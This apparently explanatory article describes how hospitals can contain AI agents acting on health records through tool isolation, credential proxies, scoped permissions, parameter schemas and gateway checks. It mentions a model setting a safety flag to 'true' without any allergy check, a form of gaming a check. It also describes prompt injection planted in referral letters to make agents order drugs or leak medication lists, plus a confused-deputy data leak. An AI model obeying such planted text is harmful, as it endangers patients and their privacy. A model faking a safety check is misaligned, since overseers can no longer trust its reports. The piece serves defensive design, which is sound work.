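# Tool Isolation, Parameter Checks and Kill Switches for AI Agents in Hospital Systems

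## How an agent's words become actions in a hospital

A large language model takes in text and computes text that might follow it. On its own it cannot open a chart, book a bed or order a drug. An AI agent is a language model connected in a loop to software that can. The model picks an operation, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. Hospitals are beginning to connect agents to their records, scheduling and ordering systems, though *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most research still takes place in benchmarks and controlled evaluations.

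When an agent can act on hospital systems, a wrong output may lead to a wrong action. Engineers have four main ways to limit the damage, all of them older than language models. They can isolate each operation from the rest of the hospital's systems, restrict the values it accepts (to block an absurd dose, for example), and design it so that repeating a request has no further effect. They can also add a kill switch, a control outside the model that stops the agent or one of its operations. These controls apply around the point where the model's text becomes a request to a hospital system.

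### The loop, the tools and the record

A tool is a function that other software can run at the agent's request, such as searching for laboratory results or creating an order. Developers give the model a list of tools and describe the parameters each one needs. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a short structured block containing the tool's name and parameter values.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks adapted from real specialist consultations. At each turn, the model receives the instruction and the full interaction history so far, and emits one or more tool calls. The surrounding program runs them and adds the results to the history. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, reaches a step limit or triggers a safeguard. The tasks need 27 tool calls on average, so a single request typed by a doctor may set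 off a couple of dozen requests to hospital systems, and nobody reviews these individually unless the hospital has arranged for it. The model also works only from the parts of the record it has fetched, never the whole record.

The electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital's system for patient data and orders. The major EHR vendors support a standard web interface to it called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, or FHIR. HL7, the standards organisation behind FHIR, explains it to clinicians by comparing it to a records room. Each resource, such as a laboratory result, a prescription or a referral, is a paper form. Forms of one type share a cabinet, and a clerk at the door takes requests to search, read, create, update or delete them. In software, these requests are web commands, which the US National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* lists as GET,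 POST, PUT and DELETE. GET fetches a resource and POST creates one. HL7 also warns that the specification does not attempt to define good clinical practice, so the standard itself does not stop a system from accepting a well-formed order for the wrong drug.

### One potassium order, step by step

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a simulated health record for testing agents, includes a task that makes a good running example. The agent must check a patient's potassium and, if it is low, order a replacement according to a dosing rule. The order is routine but dangerous, because either too much or too little potassium can stop the heart.

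Suppose the hospital's rule is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) by mouth for every 0.1 mEq per litre below 3.5. The agent starts with a search for the patient's latest potassium result. Its tool call goes to a tool gateway, software between the agent and the hospital systems that checks each call and runs or refuses it. The gateway sends a GET request to the FHIR server, the server returns a value of 3.1 with the time of the blood sample, and the loop adds that text to the model's input. The shortfall is 0.4, so the dose should be 40 mEq. The model now emits a second tool call, which in simplified form might look like this:

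```
tool:        create_medication_order
patient:     Patient/1234
medication:  potassium chloride, oral
dose:        40
unit:        mEq
status:      active
intent:      order
```

At this point the block is only text, like a sentence recommending potassium, and has not affected the patient or the record. If the program crashed now, nothing would reach the ward. The block takes effect only when the gateway accepts the call, attaches the hospital's credentials and sends a POST request. The server then files a new form, gives it a number and returns a confirmation. The record now contains an order that other people and machines will act on.

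HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, the specification for this form, places it first in the sequence of prescribing, dispensing and administering a drug. The pharmacist who dispenses the drug and the nurse who administers it each have their own form later in the sequence, and either may catch a mistake. But they see an order in the usual queue and format, and neither saw the exchange that produced it. The form has a field for the requester, which can be a device, so a hospital can at least mark an agent's orders as such. However, HL7 defines the requester as the party with "responsibility for its activation", a description that fits software poorly.

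The last two lines of the block, its status and intent, affect whether the record treats the request as an order or a suggestion. According to HL7's *Medication request intent*, a "proposal" is a suggestion that gives nobody authority to act, a "plan" is an intention that authorises nobody else to act, and an "order" carries that authority. The status field makes a similar distinction between "draft" and "active". If the gateway rewrites the agent's block to "draft" and "proposal", the same drug at the same dose enters the record as something for a doctor to consider. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on this kind of difference. Its decision-support level covers recommendations with no action, while at the next level up, a supervised agent gathers earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician's signature.

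Small errors elsewhere in the block can be serious. One extra character in the tool call changes a dose from 40 to 400. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in recorded agent runs, including tenfold overdoses and units changed from mEq to milligrams without changing the number. Her rules put a tenfold overdose in the top tier of potential harm, which covers permanent injury and death, though no clinician reviewed the tiers.

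Doctors do not usually dictate these fields either. They talk in shorthand, and the model has to work out which patient, drug and result they mean. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, using 324 four-turn sessions built from real hospital records. Some turns called for a write operation whose parameters the model had to infer from the earlier conversation, after a phrase as loose as "given all this". They concluded that leading models were still unreliable at such tasks. Many of the values in a tool call are therefore guesses, usually good ones, but the format cannot show that they are uncertain.

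### Routes that bypass the tool call

Without tools, a model's output is only text that a person must act on. A doctor who reads "give 40 mEq of potassium" has to enter the order herself, and any checks the hospital applies to her other orders apply to this one too. Tools remove this manual step, so they are the main path from language to action, and the controls are placed there.

An agent's text can lead to action in other ways, first through the doctor who reads it. If the text is wrong and she believes it, the patient gets the wrong drug without any tool call, and no gateway can prevent that. But each action still has to go through a trained person, who works at human speed.

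Some agents, such as those Xu and colleagues describe, turn a clinician's question into SQL or Python code and run it against a patient database. Running code is also a tool call, but its parameter is an entire program. A gateway can compare a dose with a limit in a microsecond, but it cannot, in general, work out everything a program might do before it runs. Protection therefore has to come mostly from the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, network addresses and credentials the running code can reach.

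An agent can also operate a screen. It receives screenshots and sends back mouse clicks and keystrokes, so it can use the same ordering form as a clinician, perhaps under a clinician's login. The form's own warnings still appear. However, a gateway between the agent and the form would receive a click at certain coordinates followed by the keys 4 and 0, and it could not apply a dose limit without first determining what was on the screen. Named parameters are much easier to check, which is a good reason for a hospital to prefer them when it can.

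### Why the checks sit outside the model

An AI model receives the hospital's standing instructions, the doctor's request and the contents of the chart as one sequence of text. This makes it risky to simply tell the model the rules and trust it to follow them, although that would be simpler. The original MedAgentBench puts raw text from the record back into the same prompt that carries the instructions, and the loop in PhysicianBench likewise appends each result to the running history.

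Developers can label the different parts of a model's input and train the model to give some labels more weight than others. This helps, but the labels are input to the same computation as the text they mark, and the trained model usually, but not always, weights them as intended. Database engineers faced a similar weakness decades ago, when attackers typed commands into web forms, and largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation. It responds to the meaning of what it reads, so a sentence in a referral letter can affect its actions, as a sentence from the doctor can.

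Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in what an agent reads that causes it to follow their instructions. They don't need to break into the hospital, because charts routinely take in outside text, including letters from other clinics, patient messages and uploaded documents. A scanned letter might contain an instruction for any AI system that reads it to order a drug or send the medication list to an outside address. Innocent text can cause similar trouble. An agent could mistake a note from last winter that reads "give 80 mEq potassium now" for a current instruction.

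The gateway is an ordinary program with fixed rules. It receives the structured call and never interprets the letter, so nothing in the letter can override a dose limit. However, it blocks only calls that break its rules. It can refuse 400 mEq of potassium, but when a patient's potassium is low, it cannot distinguish a 40 mEq order the doctor wanted from one caused by a sentence planted in the letter.

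### Reads and writes

Engineers divide tool calls into reads, which leave the record unchanged, and writes, such as creating a medication order, which change it. Most of the controls in use focus on writes because writes affect patients, and some can't be undone almost as soon as they are made. For example, the tools in PhysicianBench include one for sending messages to patients, and nobody can cancel a message that a patient has already read.

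Even a read carries risk, because it copies patient data into the model's input. From there the data may pass into logs, onto the servers of the company that runs the model, or into the parameters of the next tool call. If the agent opens the wrong patient's chart, it may have breached that patient's privacy even if it takes no further action. Xu and colleagues note that clinical systems with access to such data must comply with privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union.

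Checking only an agent's final answer can miss breaches of this sort. Ghafouri made 60 faulty runs in which a read or a write used another real patient's record number, and in half of them the final answer was the same as in the correct run. A bad read can also spoil a later write. For example, if the agent calculates a potassium dose from last week's result, the dose will be wrong even if the arithmetic is right.

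### MedAgentBench, the simulated record

Researchers cannot test this on real patients, and several of the experiments on hospital agents use MedAgentBench or a benchmark built from it. Half of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks only read the record, and the other half are of types that can require a write. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, reports that two internal-medicine physicians wrote the tasks and that the 100 de-identified patient profiles come from a Stanford research repository. The profiles include up to five years of laboratory tests, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures and medication orders. Ghafouri counts 785,207 records on the server. The agent has nine functions and at most eight rounds, and in each round it can send a GET request, submit a POST request or finish. The benchmark grades retrieval tasks against reference answers and checks the content of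 any orders against rules.

The main limit of the software, as Jiang and colleagues built it, is that it never sends write (POST) requests to the server. It checks that each request is valid JSON (a common format for structured data) and reports success to the agent, so the order exists only in the transcript. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedToolFault and MedGuard* that a valid request cannot show whether an action was completed or failed, or whether a second attempt created a duplicate. An agent that looked up its own potassium order afterwards would also find no such order in the record, even though the system had just told it the order went through.

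The grading also has gaps. When Ghafouri altered 38 runs by deleting the laboratory check that should come before an order but keeping the order, the original grader passed all of them. She also found that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, presumably because most of the patients in the replacement tasks do not have low enough levels to need one, so she had to write 15 more to study dosing errors. A high score on the original benchmark is thus mostly evidence that an agent can find information and compose requests, and only weak evidence that it can prescribe correctly.

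Later work has fixed some of this. A second version of MedAgentBench, which *Medmarks* describes, added calculation tools and a memory of past failures, which help the agent more than the grading. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt the tasks so that an independent evaluator checks the final state of the record. Of their 255 test tasks, 60 require the agent to write to the record. PhysicianBench saves what the agent creates on a server, then queries the server for the expected orders. Its tasks are also much longer than MedAgentBench's, which are mostly single steps. In May 2026, GPT-5.5, the best model that Liu and colleagues tested, completed 46% of PhysicianBench's tasks on a single attempt and only 28% on all three attempts.

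## Isolating each tool

An agent might read referral letters, order drugs and send messages to patients. The simplest way to contain it is to run the whole agent in one sandbox, where all its tools share the same files, network connection and credentials. This keeps the rest of the hospital's systems out of reach, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the code that opens scanned letters can also order drugs.

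Under per-tool isolation, each tool has its own sandbox and credentials, with only the access its job requires. Only the agent's calls and the tool's results pass between them. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents, isolates tools this way, with the agent's process in one container and each tool server in another. The containers have separate files and processes. The platform gives a password or key only to the container that needs it, which is never the one that drives the model.

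### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ in how hard they are for an intruder to escape. The weakest is an ordinary process. The kernel, the core program of the operating system, stops one process from reading another's memory, but two processes under the same user account can usually open the same files. A container is a group of processes with its own files, network settings and process list, so a tool inside it cannot normally open anything outside.

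All the containers on a machine still share one kernel. They send it requests, known as system calls, whenever they open a file or a connection, and a bug in how the kernel handles a call may let an attacker take over the machine. Administrators can block the calls a tool doesn't need, but they have to work out a separate list for each tool, and some programs depend on calls too broad to filter safely.

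gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux. When a tool requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry answers from its own table and the real kernel receives nothing. The Sentry makes some system calls itself, from a restricted list, but it never passes the tool's calls straight through. To reach the host machine, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code. The price is that tools cannot use Linux features the developers have not rebuilt, and gVisor can be slow for programs that make many system calls.

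A virtual machine gives the tool its own complete kernel, behind a boundary that the processor enforces. gVisor's developers call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but each one needs its own share of memory and has to start a full kernel. Edera, a company that sells micro-virtual machines, describes them as lightweight virtual machines that give each pod (a small group of containers) its own kernel.

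The choice between these isolation methods matters less for most hospital tools than it might seem. A tool that runs model-written Python on patient data should run in gVisor or a virtual machine, because anyone who can steer the model can run a program there. But an attacker who controls a tool that fills in and sends order forms doesn't need to attack the kernel, because the hospital has already connected that tool to the ordering system. gVisor's *Security Model* says that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

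### Credential proxies and network allow-lists

A tool has to present a credential, such as a key or a password, to use a hospital system. If the agent holds the credential, an attacker who takes over the agent can copy it and use it from another computer until somebody revokes it. A credential proxy prevents this. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes one designed for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, which had not yet completed its planned move to the full design. The proxy runs in a container beside the agent's. The agent sends it a request without a key. The proxy checks the request's destination and size and the number of recent requests, then adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response.

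The hospital's key never enters the agent's container, so the model cannot print it in a log or pass it to a stranger. But an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy, which adds the key to them. Only the proxy's checks limit what the attacker can do with those requests.

A network allow-list restricts the addresses a container can connect to. In Maiti's design, the network layer blocks and logs connections to any other address. Each type of agent has its own list, and the one for operations agents contains the model provider, Slack and Telegram. Lists for individual tools could be much shorter. A note reader, for instance, needs only the FHIR server. In *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026) propose that critical parts of a hospital agent system have no direct internet access. Their paper is mainly a design,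 and they work for a company in this business.

Allow-lists take work to maintain because the IP addresses behind a web domain change as providers move traffic between servers. They also restrict where data goes without checking what it contains, so an agent allowed to post to Slack can post a patient's medication list there.

These rules would not help if the agent could edit them. *Airlock* (2026) therefore runs the gateway and the supervising software in a separate virtual machine from the agent. An agent that broke out of its container would still have to cross another boundary to change the rules.

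### Permissions inside the health record

The network rules determine whether a tool can connect to the FHIR server, and its credential determines what it can do there. SMART on FHIR, the usual standard for authorising health apps, expresses permissions as short strings called scopes. Each scope names a level of access (one patient, one user or a whole system), a type of resource and a set of letters for create, read, update, delete and search. Here are three:

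```
patient/MedicationRequest.rs   read and search one patient's medication orders
patient/MedicationRequest.c    create medication orders for that patient
user/*.cruds                   do anything the logged-in user may do
```

Reading and creating are separate permissions, and HL7's *SMART App Launch* specifies that write access does not imply read access. An order-writing tool with only the create scope (`.c`) can file a potassium order but cannot look up the patient's other drugs. The standard's first version had a single "write" permission for creating, updating and deleting, so a server that supports only that version cannot grant one without the others.

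A `patient/` scope also ties the tool to one chart, usually the one the doctor has open. The server should reject the kind of wrong-patient call that Ghafouri planted in her faulty runs, regardless of the model's confidence in the record number. This is perhaps the most useful guarantee in the scheme, because it doesn't depend on judging whether the call makes clinical sense. An agent that works through a list of patients overnight would normally use `system/` scopes, which apply to all the data the hospital has configured it to access, so it loses this guarantee unless the hospital issues fresh permission for each patient.

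Scopes are often broader than the task. In HL7's example, an app that adds blood pressure readings has a scope that lets it add any kind of observation. Similarly, an order writer with permission to create medication orders can order any drug at any dose. The second version of the standard added filters, so a tool can have access to laboratory results but not to other observations. HL7 has not yet settled which filters every server must support.

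Narrow permissions carry the risk of hiding information an agent needs. HL7 notes that a server may answer a search with a success code but leave out results the tool is not authorized to access. An agent that searches for a patient's allergies and receives an incomplete list has no sign that anything is missing, and might order a drug the patient is allergic to. A hospital should therefore check what data a restricted tool returns as well as which actions it blocks.

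*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a more general system of this kind, for ordinary web services and for agents that use a browser. A permission pairs a resource with an action, such as "June 2026" with "read". When the agent makes a call, the system works out which permissions the call needs and allows it only if the user has granted all of them. In a calendar demonstration, an agent with read access to June could not read July or add an event on 29 June. For browser agents, the system covers the forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent receives it.

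Their system cannot directly express a limit such as "purchases under 200 dollars" because it checks which resource a call touches, not the size of any number in the call. Likewise, the scopes above cannot limit doses. Permissions can keep the order writer out of other charts, but stopping it from ordering 400 mEq requires a separate parameter check.

### Borrowing a physician's login

A hospital that runs the agent under a doctor's account, instead of isolating each tool, gives the agent access to everything the doctor may read or change. In SMART terms, this scope is `user/*.cruds`. The asterisk also covers types of data the server does not hold yet, so if the hospital adds genetic results next year, the agent can read those too. It is easy to grant too much access by mistake. HL7's own table of examples pairs the goal of reading all of a patient's data with `patient/*.cruds`, which also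 permits deleting it.

A hospital gives a doctor wide access because she may have to treat almost anyone in an emergency. It relies on her training and her fear of losing her licence to keep her from misusing that access, but neither restrains an agent. An agent given the same access to look up one patient's potassium result could open every chart the doctor can, and write orders for those patients, until the session ended.

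When an agent uses a doctor's login, its orders carry her name, so an investigator cannot easily tell which orders she placed herself. If the agent malfunctions, the quickest way to stop it is to disable the account she is using to treat patients. If each tool has its own identity, the hospital can disable the order-writing tool without interrupting the doctor's access or the note-reading tool.

### Three tools and what an attacker gains

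The agent described at the start of this section has three tools: a note reader that fetches letters and notes, an order writer that creates medication orders, and a messenger that sends text to patients. An attacker might exploit a bug in one tool's code, for example with a malformed scan that crashes the note reader and runs a program hidden in the file. The table compares two designs. In the first, all three tools share the doctor's login. In the second, each tool has its own sandbox, its own credential and access to a single patient.

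| Tool the attacker controls | All tools share the doctor's login | Each tool has its own credential |
|---|---|---|
| Note reader | Every chart the doctor can open, orders for those patients, and messages to them | One patient's notes, and the power to return false text to the model |
| Order writer | The same | New orders for one patient, for any drug at any dose |
| Messenger | The same | Messages to one patient, and whatever text the agent passes to the tool for sending |

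With the shared login, an attacker who breaks the least important tool, probably the messenger, can do as much damage as one who breaks the order writer. Separate credentials limit the damage to one patient instead of a whole list. The order writer is still dangerous to that patient, because its permissions allow it to write a lethal order.

The note reader can also do harm through the model, which can call the other two tools. An attacker who controls the note reader can return a "letter" that instructs the agent to order a drug. A prompt injection planted in a genuine letter does the same without needing a bug in the note reader.

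### Harm through permitted tools

Suppose the planted sentence is an instruction to send the patient's medication list to a "new family contact", and the messenger can write to contacts as well as patients. The note reader opens the letter containing that sentence, and the agent then fetches the medication list and calls the messenger to send it. Each of these actions is permitted, so the data leaves the hospital without any sandbox failing or credential leaking.

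Isolating each tool cannot prevent what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, which *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) defines for agents as the use of a legitimate capability for an unintended person or purpose. The model receives the results of every tool and can copy text from one to the next. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sequences of calls, which may be unsafe even when each call looks harmless.

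Private data can also leak between tools without an attacker. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, gave one model both a medical appointment app and a travel app. A user booked an appointment and mentioned recent heart surgery, then asked for a flight to Paris. The travel app's description invited the model to share any personal information it had, and the model included the user's heart surgery, hypertension and asthma in the booking.

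Permissions control what an agent can access, but the problem here comes from what it does with that access. *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) compares 38 recorded attacks on AI systems with the security model of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which deals mainly with access. It found no directly relevant control for 59.7% of the attack stages. The paper argues for its own extension of CISA's model, so the exact figure deserves some caution. It proposes adding "least agency" to least privilege, which means also limiting how often an agent may act, under what conditions and towards whom.

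### Separating readers from writers

One answer is to split the model as well as the tools. A reading model handles the letters without any tools that act, while a separate ordering model has those tools but never receives the letters. An ordinary program passes only values in fixed fields between them, such as a potassium level and a date. A sentence in a letter cannot reach the ordering model because no field can hold it. Jing and colleagues count CaMeL, a 2025 design, and several privilege-separation proposals as steps in this general direction, from relying on prompts to having software enforce the boundaries.

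IsolateGPT, an early tool-isolation system, runs each app in its own process with its own copy of the model. A central hub carries messages between the apps in formats that they declare beforehand. Programs can check dates and whole numbers automatically, while free text generally needs the user's approval. Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against GPT-4 in this system and in a version without isolation. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, while with isolation, 7.6% got as far as a box asking the user for permission, and every box carried a warning. The protection depends on whether users read the warnings, and the attack tests did not measure how people would respond to them. The rates could also be quite different for current models, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

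Isolation did not reduce the system's accuracy on ordinary tasks, but it made the system slower and more expensive to run. About three-quarters of the test queries took less than 30% longer. The two that needed ten or more apps took 127 seconds on average instead of 58. A sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much. The approvals may be a bigger burden in a hospital. On tasks as long as PhysicianBench's, a doctor who has to approve even a third of the tool calls will soon stop reading what she approves.

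Fixed fields do not guarantee that the values in them are true. Suppose the reading model takes a potassium level from an outside laboratory's letter, and someone has doctored the letter so that the model returns 2.1 instead of 3.1. The number is in the correct format, but under the dosing rule in the running example it raises the order from 40 mEq to 140 mEq. Wu and colleagues also excluded attacks within a single app, so their design does not address a note reader that misreads its own notes.

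### Rules about where data may go

A less drastic option is a data-flow rule, which labels information by its source and restricts where it can go. For instance, once an agent has opened a document from outside the hospital, the gateway could hold every outgoing message until a person approves it. To enforce this, the gateway only has to record which tools have run.

It is hard to decide what the label should cover. A model computes its output from all of its input, so the gateway cannot tell which parts of a message came from the letter. The safe assumption is that all of them did, but then the rule also applies when a patient asks for a plain-language summary of her cardiologist's letter. Separating readers from writers has the same problem. If a doctor tells the agent to carry out the letter's recommendations, the text has to affect the orders, so the hospital cannot keep it away from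 the ordering model. The hospital can require human approval for these tasks or decide that the agent will not do them.

All of these designs need someone to list which permission each call requires and update the list whenever a vendor changes its software. Sharma and Grossman consider this the main practical limitation of their system, because a mistake in the list either blocks legitimate work or allows forbidden work. Their system's permissions also last until someone removes them. A user who lets an agent edit one appointment may also have let it delete another on the same day. Permissions that expire after one use would prevent this, but would mean more requests for approval.

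Staff who tire of those requests will look for a way to turn them off. Sharma and Grossman include a setting called YOLO, in which a language model writes and grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. They describe it as insecure and suitable only for experiments or for cases where a log is enough. A hospital that used it could see afterwards which charts the agent had opened, but could not prevent the agent from opening them.

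## Allow-lists and strict parameter schemas

Isolation can confine an order-writing tool to one patient's chart, but the tool can still order any drug at any dose for that patient. A hospital can limit these orders by checking the contents of each tool call before it runs and refusing any call that does not match a description written in advance.

### Propose, validate, execute

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the agent's loop as a series of equations. Three of them matter here, in simplified form:

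```
proposed action  =  model(observation, memory)
checked action   =  validate(proposed action)
new state        =  execute(old state, checked action)
```

The last line takes only the checked action as its input. If the actual software works this way, nothing the model writes can affect the hospital without passing the check.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a common way to build these checks. The framework (the program that runs the agent's loop) runs a small piece of checking code, called a hook, before every tool call, and the tool cannot start until the hook returns a decision.

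Where the check runs also matters. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) present a firewall that patches itself into the agent's program and sends each tool call to a separate server for a decision. They state that it does not protect against calls made outside that program, for example by a script that contacts the hospital's systems directly. A hospital can close this gap by putting the check in the gateway that holds the credentials. The record system then rejects any call that bypasses the gateway, because the call lacks credentials.

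A check can refer a call to a person instead of allowing or denying it. The runtime that Jin and colleagues built does this with a "prompt" outcome, alongside "allow" and "deny". Its fixed safety checks run before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission added for convenience cannot override them. AEGIS has a similar "pending" outcome, which pauses the whole agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer looks at the call.

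### Refusing by default

An allow-list permits only what it names, while a block-list permits everything except what it names. Much of AEGIS works as a block-list, searching the text in each call for 22 patterns associated with known attacks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss attacks it has no pattern for. A block-list of dangerous drug orders would have the same weakness, because it would need an entry for every drug, unit and route, including drugs the hospital has not bought yet.

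No allow-list or block-list will be complete, but for medication orders, gaps in an allow-list are much easier to tolerate. They stop legitimate orders, and the doctor who wanted the order will usually notice within the hour. A gap in a block-list lets a harmful order through, and perhaps nobody notices until the patient is ill. The case for allow-lists is weaker when the agent is reading records, because a silent refusal could hide an allergy.

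The software should also refuse a call by default when the check itself fails. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested checks on an airline booking agent, and their software let a call through if a check crashed. They chose this so that bugs in the checks wouldn't block good calls, which is reasonable in an experiment. In a hospital, the same design could let a bug in the dose check turn off the dose limit without anyone knowing.

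### A tool for potassium and a tool for everything

An allow-list is harder to write for a tool that can do more. In MedAgentBench (Jiang et al.), the agent composes the entire web request, including the address and the data to send. MedAgentBench gives the model formal descriptions of the available functions, but the software does not enforce them, so an order can name any drug.

PhysicianBench has a separate tool for medication orders, which is an improvement. Liu and colleagues list its main fields as the patient, drug name, dose and frequency. The model enters the drug and frequency as text, so the fields themselves do little to limit which drug it can order.

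A hospital could instead build a tool that only orders potassium replacement. Its parameter schema, a machine-checkable statement of what a call may contain, might look like this in JSON Schema, the usual notation:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "drug":   { "enum": ["KCL-TABLET", "KCL-LIQUID"] },
    "dose":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 10,
                "maximum": 60, "multipleOf": 10 },
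    "unit":   { "const": "mEq" },
    "route":  { "enum": ["oral", "feeding-tube"] },
    "result": { "type": "string",
                "pattern": "^Observation/[A-Za-z0-9.-]{1,64}$" }
  },
  "required": ["drug", "dose", "unit", "route", "result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The codes and limits are illustrative, not clinical advice. An `enum` lists the permitted values, and a `const` permits only one. The `result` field holds the record number of the potassium test the agent relied on. The last line rejects any field the schema does not name.

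Ignoring differences in the test cited, this tool can place only 24 different orders (two products, six doses and two routes). A pharmacist could review them all before the hospital turned the tool on, which would be impossible for a tool that accepts any FHIR request. She would probably object to the six orders that give a tablet through a feeding tube, because nurses should not crush slow-release potassium tablets. The developers could then add a condition linking product and route, or split the tool in two.

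The drawback of narrow tools is that the hospital needs a separate one for each routine job, and someone has to build and maintain them all. They therefore suit frequent, predictable orders but are a poor fit for the open-ended consultations in PhysicianBench.

### Taking the patient's identity from the session

The schema has no field for the patient, so the model cannot enter the wrong patient. When a doctor starts the agent from a chart, the hospital's software records which chart it was, and the gateway adds that patient's identifier to every order in the session.

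In the benchmarks, by contrast, the model must supply the patient identifier for every tool that Du and colleagues gave their agents and for the order-writing tools in PhysicianBench. The model can therefore name the wrong patient in these tests, an error that a hospital could prevent by binding each session to one patient. The `patient/` permissions in SMART on FHIR guard against the same mistake at the server. An agent that works through a list overnight can have a new session for each patient. Session binding doesn't help if a doctor has opened the wrong chart, since the gateway will use that patient's identifier.

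The same reasoning applies to any field the hospital's software can fill in. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) required models to output two safety flags, one for checking allergies and one for checking drug interactions. The only valid value for each was "true". When a model answered "false", the software reported an error and asked it to correct the field. The easiest correction is to write "true", which the schema accepts whether or not anyone has looked at the patient's allergies. A gateway that ran the allergy check itself could set the flag from the result.

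### Five calls through the gateway

Suppose the patient's potassium is 3.1 and the correct call orders 40 mEq by mouth, citing this morning's test. Here are five faulty versions of that call and the check that stops each one.

| Fault in the call | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The unit is mg instead of mEq | Form: the schema permits only mEq |
| The dose is 400 | Form: the maximum is 60 |
| There is an extra field, "repeat: every 2 hours" | Form: the schema permits no unlisted fields |
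| The potassium test belongs to another patient | Session binding and a reference to existing records |
| The test is this patient's, but a week old | A check of clinical context |

The wrong unit would leave the patient virtually untreated, because 40 mg of potassium chloride is only about half a milliequivalent. The schema rejects the call without having to convert the dose or assess its effect.

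The dose range catches every tenfold error, in either direction, because the smallest permitted dose is 10 mEq and ten times that is over the maximum. But if the model doubles a dose from 20 to 40 mEq, the call passes. A range is certain to catch an error only when the dose is off by a factor larger than the ratio of the maximum to the minimum, which is six here. This is another reason to prefer narrow tools, since a single range wide enough for every drug in the pharmacy would catch almost no errors.

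The extra field is a less obvious danger. JSON Schema permits unlisted fields unless the schema forbids them. If the tool copied every field it received into the order, the patient could receive twelve doses a day instead of one.

The wrong-patient call is the hardest of the first four. If the model tried to name another patient, the gateway would refuse the call, because "patient" is an unlisted field. But session binding alone would not stop an agent that confused two patients and cited the other one's potassium test. The gateway would add the identifier of the patient whose chart is open and file an order in the right chart based on someone else's blood test. To prevent that, the gateway has to look up the cited record and confirm that it exists, is a potassium test and belongs to the patient in the session.

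The outdated test passes all of these checks because it is real, measures potassium and belongs to the right patient. Since that test, however, the patient has taken a course of potassium, and her level is now 4.8. No schema can catch this fault, because a schema checks only the contents of the call, and the fault is apparent only from the rest of the chart.

### Checks that read the chart

A gateway can go beyond schemas and read the record before it permits a write. Reddy and colleagues built such checks for their airline agent. In their benchmark, a cancellation tool confirms that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. The tool reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that all went well. A FHIR server that accepts any well-formed potassium order is similarly permissive.

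Their checks, which they call gates, are short programs with no language model in them. Before each write, a gate reads the current database and tests one rule, such as whether the fare allows a cancellation. Another gate blocks any change to a record that the agent has not read in the current session. A hospital could write a gate that requires the cited potassium test to be the patient's latest and less than, say, twelve hours old. This gate would stop the fifth call.

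*Sapien* (2026) instead provides a language for rules about whole sequences of tool calls. A rule can store a value that one call returned and compare it with a value in a later call. For instance, a hospital could require that every potassium order cite the test that the agent's last search returned. This rule prevents the agent from citing an old test by mistake, but it compares the order only with what the agent has already read. It will miss a new result that the laboratory files a minute after the search, which a gate that reads the live record will catch.

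Each of these rules covers one fault that somebody anticipated. The latest test result may be wrong because a nurse drew the blood from an arm with a drip in it. A normally correct dose may be dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing. A hospital can add a rule for kidney function too, but it cannot list every reason a reasonable-looking order might be wrong.

### Constrained generation

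Companies that supply language models offer constrained generation, which makes output follow a schema as the model writes it. A model writes in small pieces, called tokens, by computing a probability for each possible next token and picking one. Before each pick, the software rules out every token that would break the schema, so the model cannot write "mg" where the unit must be "mEq".

According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, strict tool use guarantees that the tool's name is valid and that the parameters match the schema. Constrained generation prevents errors like those Shen found when asking three small open models to write structured clinical decisions. Even with the schema and two examples in the prompt, between 8% and 14% of the outputs broke the schema. Almost all of the errors were in Shen's two formatting categories, such as "BD" for twice a day where the schema required "BID".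 A safety flag set to "false" would fall into the same categories, so some of the errors may have been more than formatting.

Anthropic lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" among the benefits. That is fair for the form of a call, but a hospital should still keep the check at the gateway. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends constrained generation as the first layer, but says it does not replace validation by the application.

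One reason is that constrained generation supports only part of JSON Schema. AWS lists minimum, maximum and "multiple of" among the features its service doesn't support, and the potassium dose limit uses all three. Since the doses come in steps of ten, the hospital can instead list the six permitted values, much as Anthropic's examples list the numbers one to ten for airline passengers. Listing every value would be impractical for a drug that doctors dose by weight to a decimal place.

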